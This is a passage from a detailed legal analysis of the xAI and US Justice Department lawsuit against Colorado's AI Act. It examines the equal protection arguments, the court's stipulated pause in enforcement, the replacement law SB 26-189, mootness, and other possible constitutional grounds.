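Both sides can use this opinion. Colorado could argue that "unlawful" brings Kennedy's limits into the act, so the mortgage company would not be liable for a gap that income and debt explain. The government could reply that the act does not state these limits, and that a company would have to apply them to itself and face a penalty of $20,000 per violation if it got them wrong. That risk supports the government's complaint about companies having to act before any "judicial finding of unlawfulness".

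When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in 2024, he helped the challengers by writing that it regulates the results of AI use "regardless of intent" and departs from the usual practice of prohibiting discriminatory conduct, according to DLA Piper (2024). xAI quoted the remark three times. But a governor's opinion does not bind a court, and laws against disparate impact have applied regardless of intent since *Griggs*.

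xAI's complaint also contains material that helps the state. To show that Colorado did not need the act, the company argued that federal statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. It cited pending or recent lawsuits over hiring software, insurance fraud detection and tenant screening, including a disparate-impact claim against the software company Workday. If federal law already reaches the outcomes of algorithms, Colorado did not invent that liability.

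The reasonable-care standard also weakens the claim that companies were responsible for outcomes. Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so a company could have complied even if its results were unequal. The government's best reply is that the act required deployers to conduct a yearly review "to ensure" that a system "is not causing algorithmic discrimination", which sounds like a duty to achieve a result. The presumption of reasonable care also gives deployers limited protection, because it depends on compliance with the whole section, including this review. Even so, the words "unlawful" and "reasonable care" together make it hard to read the act as a ban on unequal results.

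### Looking for disparities and using quotas

The government's case is stronger if companies could not realistically comply without treating people differently by race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the closest Supreme Court decision on this point. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to its firefighters, and white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters who would have been in line for promotion sued.

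The Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that throwing out the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had little evidence beyond the gap in scores.

Like New Haven, the mortgage company that moves nine loans from group A to group B has seen the results, disliked their racial pattern and taken something away from people who had qualified. If the Colorado AI Act really required this, it would require companies to break federal law.

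But Kennedy, who also wrote the majority opinion in *Ricci*, explained in it that an employer designing a test may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Checking a model for useless factors before using it is much more like designing a test than throwing out its results. This defence works best for developers, who can make changes before release. It is less secure for deployers that change a model already in use, although a change that affects only future applicants doesn't take a promised loan away from anyone.

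*Inclusive Communities* supports the same distinction. Kennedy wrote there that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve a housing problem by race-neutral means. A company must count a group's results to find out whether its model disadvantages that group, but it can do so without applying a different standard to anyone. Mortgage lenders already collect data on applicants' race under federal law.

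The government can answer that the purpose is still racial, because the company dropped the house-move factor over its effect on group B and would not have looked for it otherwise. Justice Antonin Scalia made the point more generally in his *Ricci* concurrence, writing that Title VII's disparate-impact rules put a "racial thumb on the scales" by making employers decide on the basis of racial outcomes. He predicted that the Court would eventually have to settle whether such rules are compatible with equal protection. The Court left that question open in *Ricci* because the firefighters had already won under Title VII.

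Lower courts have mostly rejected the view that a racial aim makes a race-neutral rule unconstitutional. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia. The school had dropped its entrance exam partly in the hope of admitting a more diverse class, but the policy did not consider any applicant's race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, although Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas wanted to. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so Scalia's question is still open. Three of the five justices in the *Inclusive Communities* majority, Kennedy, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, have also since left the Court.

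Under current precedent, the defender has the stronger argument about neutral corrections such as dropping the useless factor. The government would probably need the Supreme Court to adopt something close to Scalia's view.

### When pressure becomes compulsion

The Equal Protection Clause binds states, not private companies. If a lender chooses to use quotas, it may break a civil rights statute, but Colorado has not violated the Constitution. The Justice Department must therefore show that the state is responsible for the lender's choice.

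A state cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the last step to a private company. In *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered rules that required radio stations to compare the racial make-up of their staff with that of the local workforce. The court found that the rules pressured stations to hire by race, even though they imposed no quota and the FCC described them as a way to encourage wider recruitment. It applied strict scrutiny and held them unconstitutional. In 2001 the same court struck down all of the revised rules because one of the two options they gave stations required them to report the race and sex of their job applicants.

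These rulings are probably the closest support for the government's argument about pressure, though they do not bind a judge in Colorado. Requiring a company to measure results by race, report them and explain its response can push it towards better-looking numbers even if no rule sets a target. Colorado's act would have required much the same of deployers, whose annual assessments had to list the steps taken to reduce any risk of discrimination.

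The Colorado AI Act differed from the FCC's rules in two important ways. First, it set no numerical benchmark, whereas the FCC gave stations one by having its staff look less closely at those whose minority employment reached a set share of the local workforce. Second, it prohibited the remedy that the government feared. The act protected people of every race, so lowering the required score for group B would be unlawful treatment of group A, and a company that adopted a racial quota to reduce one risk under the act would create another.

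The diversity exemption complicates that second answer. If the exemption covers the lower score, the company could adopt the quota without any risk under the act. The company would then have a reason to prefer quotas to doing nothing, which would make the government's argument about compulsion much stronger.

### The exemption for diversity

The exemption's scope depends on the word "pool". In hiring, the applicant pool is the set of people who apply, and an employer can expand it by advertising more widely without favouring anyone in the selection. On this reading, the exemption covered outreach. The mortgage company could use AI to find neighbourhoods where few people apply for loans and send information to residents, but it could not approve their applications on easier terms. The words "sole purpose" also point to a narrow exemption, since a model used to decide who gets a loan has other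 purposes.

But the text also mentions a "customer" pool, which is harder to limit to outreach. A lender gains customers by approving loans, so approving more applicants expands the pool. xAI read the exemption roughly this way and argued that a developer could escape the duty of care by building preferences into its model. No court has decided which reading is right.

On the broad reading, Colorado would have trouble defending the exemption after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated equal protection principles by considering applicants' race in admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts found the universities' aims, such as training future leaders and gaining the educational benefits of diversity, too vague for a court to measure. He also objected that the programmes used race as a negative for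 some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no logical end point. His point that an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another when places are limited also applies to the 102 loans.

"Diversity" and "historical discrimination" are at least as vague as the universities' aims. The Court also held in *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989) that a government needs a strong basis in evidence before it uses race to remedy past discrimination. Richmond had no such evidence when it reserved 30% of the value of its construction contracts for minority-owned businesses. As xAI pointed out, the Colorado AI Act contains no findings about discrimination, past or present. If strict scrutiny applied, the exemption would probably fail.

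But *Students for Fair Admissions* concerned institutions that considered the race of individual applicants. The Court did not rule on disparate-impact laws or on companies that check their results for bias. The decision threatens racial preferences that the exemption might protect, but it is much less relevant to the duty of reasonable care.

Colorado could also argue that exempting conduct from a law does not authorise it. The exemption would only have removed certain uses of AI from this act, and Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the state's own discrimination laws would still have applied to them. A lender that required a lower score from group B would still break federal law. States often leave conduct unregulated without becoming responsible for it.

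The government's best precedent against this is *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967). California voters amended the state constitution to let property owners refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment 5–4 because it encouraged private racial discrimination, even though it required none. But that amendment wiped out existing protections and put a right to discriminate into the state constitution, while Colorado's exemption left every other discrimination law in place.

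Even if the government had won on the exemption, it might have gained little. Under Colorado law, a court can generally strike an invalid provision and keep the rest of a statute if the rest can stand on its own. A judge could have struck the diversity exemption, the part xAI and the department objected to most loudly, and left nearly all of the act in force, including the duty of care, the assessments and the disclosures.

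### Challenging a law before anyone has applied it

xAI and the government went to court more than two months before the act was due to take effect. They were entitled to do so. As xAI noted, the Supreme Court lets a company challenge a law before it is penalised if the law arguably covers its conduct and it has good reason to fear enforcement. Weiser had not promised to leave xAI alone.

Winning at that stage is harder because, under *United States v. Salerno* (1987), someone who challenges a law in all its applications generally has to show that none of them is valid. The mortgage company that drops a useless factor is a serious obstacle, because it seems to comply without treating anyone differently. The government would have to show that such companies are not really complying, or that the act's text is discriminatory however companies respond to it.

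The political parties in *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008) faced this difficulty when they challenged a new primary election system before the state had used it. They argued that voters would wrongly think the parties had endorsed certain candidates. The Supreme Court refused to strike the system down based on speculation about voters, because the state could design its ballots to prevent confusion. Weiser likewise had the power to issue rules under the Colorado AI Act, and could have used them to state that a statistical gap alone proves nothing, that companies must not use racial quotas, and that the exemption covers only outreach.

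The government could reply that a law that classifies by race on its face is invalid from the first day, and that companies should not have to rebuild their systems while they wait for an enforcement case. This reply is stronger for the attack on the exemption, which is based on the words of the statute, than for the claim about compelled discrimination. The latter depends on a prediction about how companies would behave, and no company had yet filed an assessment or changed a model to satisfy the attorney general.

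## What the Colorado court ordered

No judge has yet weighed these arguments. In April 2026, the federal court in Colorado issued two important unopposed orders. One let the United States join the case, and the other temporarily barred enforcement of the Colorado AI Act and paused the lawsuit.

The orders came from different judges. The case first went to Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung, but a magistrate judge can preside over a whole civil case only if every party agrees. xAI agreed but at least one other party did not, so Chief Judge Daniel Domenico took over on 14 April, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Domenico sent scheduling, discovery and other preliminary matters back to Chung. On motions that could decide the case, Chung can only recommend a ruling.

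### How the United States became a party

The Justice Department filed its motion to intervene on Friday 24 April, and Domenico granted it the same day in a short docket entry. The federal rules of procedure require a court to let a party intervene if it applies in time and a federal statute gives it an unconditional right to do so. Domenico found that right in section 902 of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2).

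This provision lets the attorney general join somebody else's equal protection case about race, sex or a similar trait by certifying its public importance. Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, signed a one-page certificate. The certificate left Judge Domenico little discretion (Cole wrote that it left none), but he still had to decide whether the motion was timely. He found that it was, because xAI had sued only fifteen days earlier, Colorado's lawyer had entered the case that same day, and the scheduling conference was almost two months off.

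Colorado did not oppose the motion. It could have argued that xAI was objecting to rules for its product, and that nobody had denied the company anything because of race or sex. Because the motion was unopposed, Domenico did not need to assess xAI's equal protection claim, and he noted only that the company had brought it.

This route helps to explain why the department pleaded only equal protection. Of xAI's six claims, only the equal protection claim gave the government a right to join. To argue only free speech or interstate commerce, the department would have had to persuade Domenico that it had a stake in the case that xAI could not adequately protect, or ask him to admit it at his discretion. Colorado could have contested either request. The department evidently saw other defects in the act, since Cole quotes its complaint as calling the act "unconstitutional in other ways too", but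 it made no separate claim about them. The law firm McDermott was therefore mistaken when it told clients, in *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), that the department had also alleged compelled speech.

The statute is probably only part of the explanation, since Trump had already told the department to look for constitutional defects in state disparate-impact laws. But Colorado seems to have been an unusually easy case for the government to enter. A law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data gives them little reason to complain of race or sex discrimination, and section 902 doesn't apply without such a complaint.

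### The order of 27 April

Later on 24 April, xAI and Attorney General Weiser asked the court to suspend the case and approve a pause in enforcement. The United States then filed a revised request for all three parties. The parties expected the legislature to rewrite the act before its session ended in May. Weiser told the court he did not intend to write rules until the session ended, or to enforce the act or any replacement until the rules were finished, according to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026).

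Chung granted the revised request the following Monday in a *Minute Order* (2026) with four numbered clauses. The fourth only disposes of the original request as moot.

Clause 1 forbids Weiser to "initiate enforcement", which includes opening an investigation, for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming motion for a preliminary injunction. Because the cut-off depends on when the violation happens, Weiser cannot pursue those violations even after the pause ends. This protects companies more than an ordinary delay, under which an attorney general could wait for the ruling and then pursue them for what they did in the meantime.

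The clause also covers "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205 enacted during this legislative session". The replacement law, SB 26-189, fits this description because the legislature passed it during the session and the parties had asked for the pause with such a bill in mind. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, a day after the session ended, but an argument that it was therefore enacted too late is unlikely to succeed. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also treats the replacement law as covered. The clause would not cover an amendment passed in 2027, since it would come from another session.

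Clause 2 gives xAI 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" to file its motion and, if necessary, an amended complaint. The rules can be for the original act or for a law that replaces it. Only the adoption of rules starts the 28 days, so Polis's signature on the replacement law in May set no deadline for xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) incorrectly reported that the passage of a replacement law would also start the period.

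Clause 3 cancels the 16 June scheduling conference and suspends all other deadlines until the court rules on the motion. These include Weiser's 12 June deadline to answer xAI's complaint, so his failure to answer does not indicate that he has conceded the case.

### The timetable with dates filled in

The state must finish its rules by 1 January 2027, when the replacement law takes effect. In late October the rules were still in draft, and businesses expected the final version only shortly before the deadline, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. In one possible timeline, Weiser adopts the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI uses all of its 28 days, and the court takes nine weeks to rule.

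| Hypothetical date | Event | Consequence under the order |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Weiser adopts the final rules | xAI's 28 days begin |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement law takes effect (actual date) | Companies have duties, but the attorney general cannot pursue violations |
| 12 January 2027 | xAI files its motion on the last permitted day | The court can consider an injunction |
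| 16 March 2027 | The court rules on the motion | The final 14 days begin |
| 30 March 2027 | The 14 days end | Last day on which clause 1 protects a violation |

On these dates, the replacement law would be in force for 89 days during which nobody could be penalised for breaking it. The attorney general could never take enforcement action against a lender for failing to give a required notice on 10 February, but could do so for the same failure on 31 March, unless an injunction from the court protected the lender.

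Only the 28-day and 14-day periods are fixed. Chung set no deadline for Weiser to adopt rules or for the court to rule, so delay by either lengthens the period without enforcement. If xAI never filed its motion, no ruling would end the protection, but xAI would be in breach of clause 2 and the attorney general could ask the court to lift the order. Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, but xAI sued him in his official capacity, so the order will also bind his successor.

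### Whether the order protects only xAI

Several accounts describe the pause as limited to xAI. Cooper and colleagues told clients in a law firm alert that the state had agreed not to enforce the act "against xAI". The Denver Gazette's *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) attributed the same limit to the motion of 24 April.

Clause 1 has no such limit. It prohibits enforcement for "alleged violations" of the act, whoever commits them. Chung named xAI in clause 2, where he meant xAI alone, and could have done so here. The order also leaves no one else free to enforce the law, because under both the original act and its replacement only the attorney general can enforce it and individuals cannot sue, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

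Shumate, the head of the Civil Division, read the pause in the same way. On 1 May he wrote that Colorado had agreed not to enforce the law "against ANY AI company", according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). He had an interest in making the result sound large, but his department had also filed the motion that Chung granted. The conflicting reports may stem from the two motions that reached the court on 24 April. Perhaps the first protected only xAI and the revised version, filed by the United States, protected everyone, but this is an inference from the sequence of filings.

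Some evidence supports the narrow reading. In the autumn, Weiser's office told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the replacement law. This reassurance would be odd if he could not pursue any violations in the first months of 2027. But the statement may have been about the period after the pause, or his staff may have drafted it without considering the lawsuit. Crenshaw complained that such a statement does not bind the attorney general. On the broad reading, however, the court order already gives companies a binding pause, though a shorter one than the twelve months Crenshaw requested.

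The wording should prevail, so the order most likely protects every company. A company outside the lawsuit could ask the court to enforce the order against the attorney general, because the federal rules let nonparties enforce an order that grants them relief. Nobody needed to test this in 2026, because neither law was in force and Weiser had no violations to pursue.

If xAI wins its motion, the injunction may protect only xAI, and other companies would then lose their protection 14 days after the ruling. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs before them need. The United States is also a party and could ask for a wider injunction, but Chung's timetable mentions only a motion from xAI.

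### An agreed pause, not a restraining order

Some reports presented the order as a defeat for Colorado. NTD reported in its headline that a judge had blocked the law. McDermott also used "blocked" in its headline, although its text correctly called the ruling a "stipulated order", meaning the parties had agreed to it. The online summary *Colorado's Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling* (2026) called it a temporary restraining order.

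A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure, usually lasting days or weeks, that a judge grants to prevent harm before there is time for a fuller hearing. To get one, or a preliminary injunction, a party normally has to show that it is likely to win and that it will otherwise suffer harm that a court cannot later repair. Chung considered neither point. He applied a test for pausing lawsuits from a 2006 Colorado case, *String Cheese Incident v. Stylus Shows*, and found that a stay would not prejudice xAI, would save the parties money and the court effort, would not hurt people outside the case, and would serve the public interest. As a magistrate judge, he also had no power to decide a contested motion for an injunction unless all the parties consented, and they had not. Federal law otherwise reserves those motions for district judges.

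Chung did not explain the finding that the pause would not hurt people outside the case, and no party had a motive to dispute it. But Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told StateScoop that delay could harm Coloradans by leaving them exposed to discriminatory decisions about jobs, housing and health care.

Konnath's *Colo. AG Agrees To Pause Enforcement Of Landmark AI Law* (2026) and MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) described the event accurately. Cole also stressed that Weiser had agreed to the freeze and that no court had imposed it, but mistakenly wrote that Domenico approved it on the Friday. Chung approved it on the Monday, and from then on an attorney general who broke the freeze would be disobeying a court.

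Shumate said that Colorado had "immediately caved", but the pause gave Weiser roughly the delay he had already asked for. In May 2025 he had signed a letter with Polis and others asking the legislature to delay the act until January 2027, and that August he called it "really problematic", according to Cole. The pause also spared him from defending in court a law he expected the legislature to replace.

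### The docket in mid-November

The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on 16 November 2026, shows no activity between Chung's order and 2 October, when a lawyer withdrew from the case. It lists no motion for a preliminary injunction and no amended complaint, and it records the relief granted so far as "none yet". The copy comes from a public archive that can lag behind the court's own system, so it might be missing a very recent filing. But the order would lead to a long gap in filings anyway, since xAI has nothing to file until Colorado adopts its rules. The state was still holding a public hearing on the draft rules on 26 October.

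## Colorado's replacement law and the future of the case

xAI's next filing will probably have to address a different law from the one it sued over. SB 26-189 (the replacement law) keeps most of the Colorado AI Act's rights for people affected by automated decisions, but it drops nearly everything the Justice Department attacked. The department may therefore have no equal protection claim left to argue.

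### What changed in the law

The Colorado AI Act required companies to prevent discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires them to tell people when software has influenced a decision about them and to offer a way to challenge a bad result. The table compares the two laws.

| Subject | Colorado AI Act | Replacement law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
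| Diversity | Exemption for expanding a pool of applicants or customers | No exemption |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | Neither; records kept for three years |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Training data, limits, testing for discrimination | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, limits, instructions |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning of probable discrimination | None |
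| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons | The decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Required, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for companies that fix their own violations | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation |

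The attorney general must offer a company the chance to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires on 1 January 2030.

The replacement law covers roughly the same fields as the old act but drops legal services. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that small companies get no exemption. This matters less than it might seem, because the old act exempted small deployers from the programme and assessments, which the new law no longer requires of anyone.

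Discrimination through AI remains illegal in Colorado. Developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, as section 6-1-1707 confirms, and complying with the notice rules is not a defence. The section requires courts to divide the fault between them, and it voids most contract terms that would shield either company from paying for its own part in the discrimination.

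The law firm Davis Polk correctly listed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the requirements that the replacement law omits. But the firm told clients that the law takes effect in January only if the attorney general finishes his rules by then. The law's effective-date section contains no such condition.

### Whether the intervention caused the repeal

A longer sequence of events suggests that the Justice Department did not bring about the replacement law, although Polis signed it twenty days after the department entered the case.

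| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the Colorado AI Act and criticises it in writing |
| May 2025 | Polis, Weiser and others ask the legislature for a delay |
| August 2025 | The legislature postpones the act from February to 30 June 2026 |
| March 2026 | Polis's working group proposes a replacement |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues |
| 24 April 2026 | The Justice Department intervenes |
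| 27 April 2026 | The court approves the pause in enforcement |
| 1 May 2026 | Senators introduce SB 26-189 |
| 7 May 2026 | The Senate passes it |
| 9 May 2026 | The House passes it |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs it |

The May 2026 dates come from FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Digital Policy Alert reports that the legislature adopted the bill on 12 May, perhaps because the Senate still had to approve the House's changes.

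The working group's draft is the best evidence that federal action did not cause Colorado to replace its AI law. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a move away from prescriptive governance and towards notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping, starting on 1 January 2027. An article on Mondaq adds that companies would keep records for at least three years and that the attorney general would write rules on how explanations should differ between fields such as housing and lending. The group proposed all of this before xAI or the department went to court, and all of it is in the law that Polis signed.

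The department could still have affected the timing. Senators introduced the bill a week after the intervention and passed it in six days. But they were in a hurry anyway, because the session ended on 13 May and the old duties were due to start on 30 June. The pause in enforcement may even have somewhat reduced the pressure to pass the bill, since companies would have been safe from enforcement for a while if it had failed.

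The people responsible for the bill said little about the lawsuit. Senate President James Coleman, one of the bill's main sponsors, said the bill "reflects years of work", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Neither he nor Polis is known to have credited the lawsuit. Weiser's office declined to comment on the intervention. Their silence is weak evidence that the lawsuit had no influence, because politicians have little reason to admit that an opponent's lawsuit influenced them.

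Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the Colorado AI Act in 2024, also led the effort to replace it, and several Republican senators signed on. A coalition that broad is unlikely to have formed in the week after the intervention. The lawsuits may have helped hold it together by making failure to replace the law riskier, especially as the president's order threatened the grants of states whose laws the task force had challenged. No public evidence shows that legislators weighed this. The intervention most likely added some urgency to a decision that Colorado's leaders had largely made already.

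### Mootness and the date of the repeal

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. A plaintiff seeking an injunction must still face harm from the law when the judge rules, and a repeal usually removes that harm. The claim is then moot, and the court must dismiss it. A claim for damages can survive because it concerns past harm, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only a declaration, an injunction and attorney's fees as the relief sought in the Colorado case.

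Courts make an exception to mootness for defendants who stop the challenged conduct voluntarily. Otherwise, a state could suspend a law when someone sued, have the case dismissed and then bring the law back. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle* (1982), a Texas city had deleted a disputed phrase from its licensing rules for arcades but intended to restore it if it could. The Supreme Court refused to treat the dispute as moot.

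A lawsuit over a repealed law can also continue if the replacement does the same kind of harm. A contractors' association brought an equal protection challenge against Jacksonville, Florida, for reserving a share of city contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities. The city then replaced the programme with a narrower one that still favoured some businesses because of their owners' race or sex. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court let the case continue because the new programme disadvantaged the contractors in the same fundamental way.

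Colorado has a much better argument for mootness than either city. No official is known to want the old act back, and its sponsor replaced it. The new law has no counterpart to the duty of care or the diversity exemption, the two features the department called discriminatory. In 2001, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado found a challenge to an Oklahoma obscenity law moot after the legislature amended the law and showed no intention of reversing the change.

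The date of the repeal complicates this argument. Under section 5 of the replacement law, nearly all of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, including the clause that repeals the Colorado AI Act. Only a few provisions, mostly about rulemaking, took effect in May. The replacement law does not change the old act's start date of 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, the old act came into force that day and will remain in force until the end of December.

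Hardly anyone seems to have read it that way. Zweifel-Keegan called the old act "never implemented", and Braidwood (2026), who runs the compliance company GLACIS, wrote that its obligations "never went live". A court might agree, since legislators are very unlikely to have meant to impose duties for six months that they had just voted to abolish. But if the literal reading is right, the claim against the old act is not yet moot, and only the court-approved pause has protected companies from enforcement since June.

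The pause might not protect companies permanently, because an order of this kind normally ends with the case. Colorado law generally preserves liability under repealed statutes. If a judge dismissed the whole lawsuit as moot without ruling on xAI's motion, the attorney general could in theory pursue a company for failing to complete an impact assessment in September 2026. xAI could cite that risk to argue that the case was not moot, and the attorney general could respond with a binding promise not to bring such cases. The United States would gain little from the same argument, since it faces no penalty under the act.

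A dismissal would probably leave xAI to pay its own lawyers. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), Virginia drivers won a preliminary injunction against a law on suspended licences before the legislature repealed the law. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover their legal fees because no court had given them lasting relief. xAI has won even less, since it has only an agreed pause.

### Whether the equal protection claim fits the new law

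To keep the case going after the repeal, xAI and the department would have to challenge the replacement law. An equal protection challenge would be hard, as the earlier mortgage example shows. Under the replacement law, the company must notify all 200 applicants that it uses an AI model. It has the same duties to the 40 people it rejects from group A and the 58 from group B. It must explain the model's role, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider their applications.

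If the model approved 60 people from each group, the company would have the same duties to the 80 rejected applicants. The law does not require it to count its results by race or explain a gap between groups, and the text does not mention race, sex or diversity. The department's argument that companies would adjust their systems to remove disparities depended on duties to look for disparities, which the replacement law dropped.

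An amended equal protection complaint would have to identify a provision that classifies people by race or sex, or that companies cannot realistically obey without doing so. It would also have to show that the attorney general enforces that provision and that an injunction against him would help remedy the alleged harm.

Section 6-1-1707 is the most likely target. The department could argue that the section exposes developers to discrimination claims over their customers' decisions, including claims about unintended effects where state law allows such claims. Because the section also limits contracts that shift this liability, a developer might try to protect itself by evening out its model's results across groups. That incentive is real, and it may be new to developers that are neither employers nor lenders.

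But the section makes nobody liable for conduct that was not already "unlawful discrimination" under other state laws. A challenge to the section would in effect be a challenge to those laws, above all the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which also applies to decisions made without software. Trump's 2025 order on disparate impact gives the department a reason to bring such a case, but the case would no longer be mainly about AI. An injunction against the attorney general would also not stop individuals from suing under those laws.

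xAI may also have trouble showing that the new law affects it. The law excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them, provided that nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and that its terms of use prohibit such decisions. If xAI does not sell Grok for hiring or lending decisions, it might escape the law by extending the ban in its consumer terms to its business customers. If it does want to sell Grok for those purposes, it can say so and challenge the documentation duties that follow. Those duties involve speech, so xAI's First Amendment claim fits the new law much better than its equal protection claim.

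The department joined the case through a statute that applies only to equal protection suits, so if xAI dropped its equal protection claim and continued with the others, the department would need another basis for staying in. The court's timetable provides for an amended complaint from xAI but not from the government, so the department would probably need the other parties' consent or the judge's permission to amend its own.

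### How far the rules have got

xAI's next deadline depends on the attorney general's final rules, which are due by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office took informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August. It promised a revised draft by 23 September. The revision bears the date of 6 October, as Crenshaw noted in the US Chamber of Commerce's comments, so the process was running about two weeks late before the public hearing on 26 October.

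At that stage, business groups asked for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, whose lawyer testified at the hearing, joined two other advocacy groups in asking for stronger rules.

No final version of the rules had appeared by early December. The draft rules would take effect on 1 January (Colorado Attorney General, 2026). Colorado rules generally take effect no sooner than twenty days after publication, so Weiser would have to publish them by about 12 December to meet that date. He could adopt them later in the month and still satisfy the statute, but they would then take effect after the law itself.

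The content of the rules could also affect the case. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft sets standards for when AI materially influences a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful human review, and it extends some duties to "midstream" developers. None of these subjects involves comparing results by race or sex. If the final rules required companies to test for disparities, they would be closer to what the department originally challenged. The draft helps xAI more with its other claims, because Crenshaw argued that several provisions still go beyond the statute.

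A concession to business, such as the twelve-month delay the Chamber wanted, could weaken xAI's request for an injunction. xAI would still have to file within 28 days of the rules' adoption, and it would struggle to show that it urgently needed protection from duties a year away.

### A new attorney general

Weiser will not be attorney general for most of what happens next in the case. Voters elected him governor on 3 November, and he succeeds Polis early in 2027 (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Colorado's secretary of state, Democrat Jena Griswold, was projected to win the race for attorney general (KOAA News 5, 2026, *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado's next Attorney General*).

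The handover does not interrupt the lawsuit, because the new attorney general automatically replaces Weiser as the defendant under the federal rules of procedure. Depending on when Weiser adopts the state rules, xAI could file its motion within days of Griswold taking office, and she would have to decide how to defend a law and rules she did not write.

Griswold is not known to have taken a position on either. Her victory over the Republican Michael Allen probably makes a friendly settlement with the Trump administration less likely. She belongs to the same party as Weiser but need not follow his enforcement priorities. She will have few people to enforce the law, as legislators gave the department $46,190 for it in the current financial year and assumed the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

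Weiser's new job strengthens the state's argument that the case is moot. He has criticised the Colorado AI Act and, as governor, could veto any bill to revive it. He will not control the state's defence, because Colorado elects its attorney general separately.

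## Interstate commerce, preemption and free speech as grounds for a challenge

If the equal protection argument no longer fits Colorado's law, the Justice Department will need other arguments there and in most other states. Bondi's memorandum put interstate commerce and preemption ahead of other grounds, but the department pleaded neither in Colorado. AI companies have relied heavily on free speech, but the government would struggle to make that argument on their behalf.

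### Commerce between the states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this power that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law about it. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, suits an administration that has no federal AI statute to rely on.

A state breaks the rule most clearly when it discriminates against out-of-state businesses. Michigan and New York let local wineries ship wine straight to customers but barred out-of-state wineries from doing the same or made it harder for them. The Court struck down both schemes in *Granholm v. Heald* (2005). A discriminatory law survives only if the state proves it has no other way to achieve a legitimate purpose, which states can rarely do.

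Challengers have also attacked laws that control conduct outside the state. Connecticut once made beer companies promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states, which limited what they could charge in Massachusetts. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down the law in language broad enough to suggest that no state may control business wholly beyond its borders. Trump drew on this idea in the executive order when he complained about state laws that apply outside the state.

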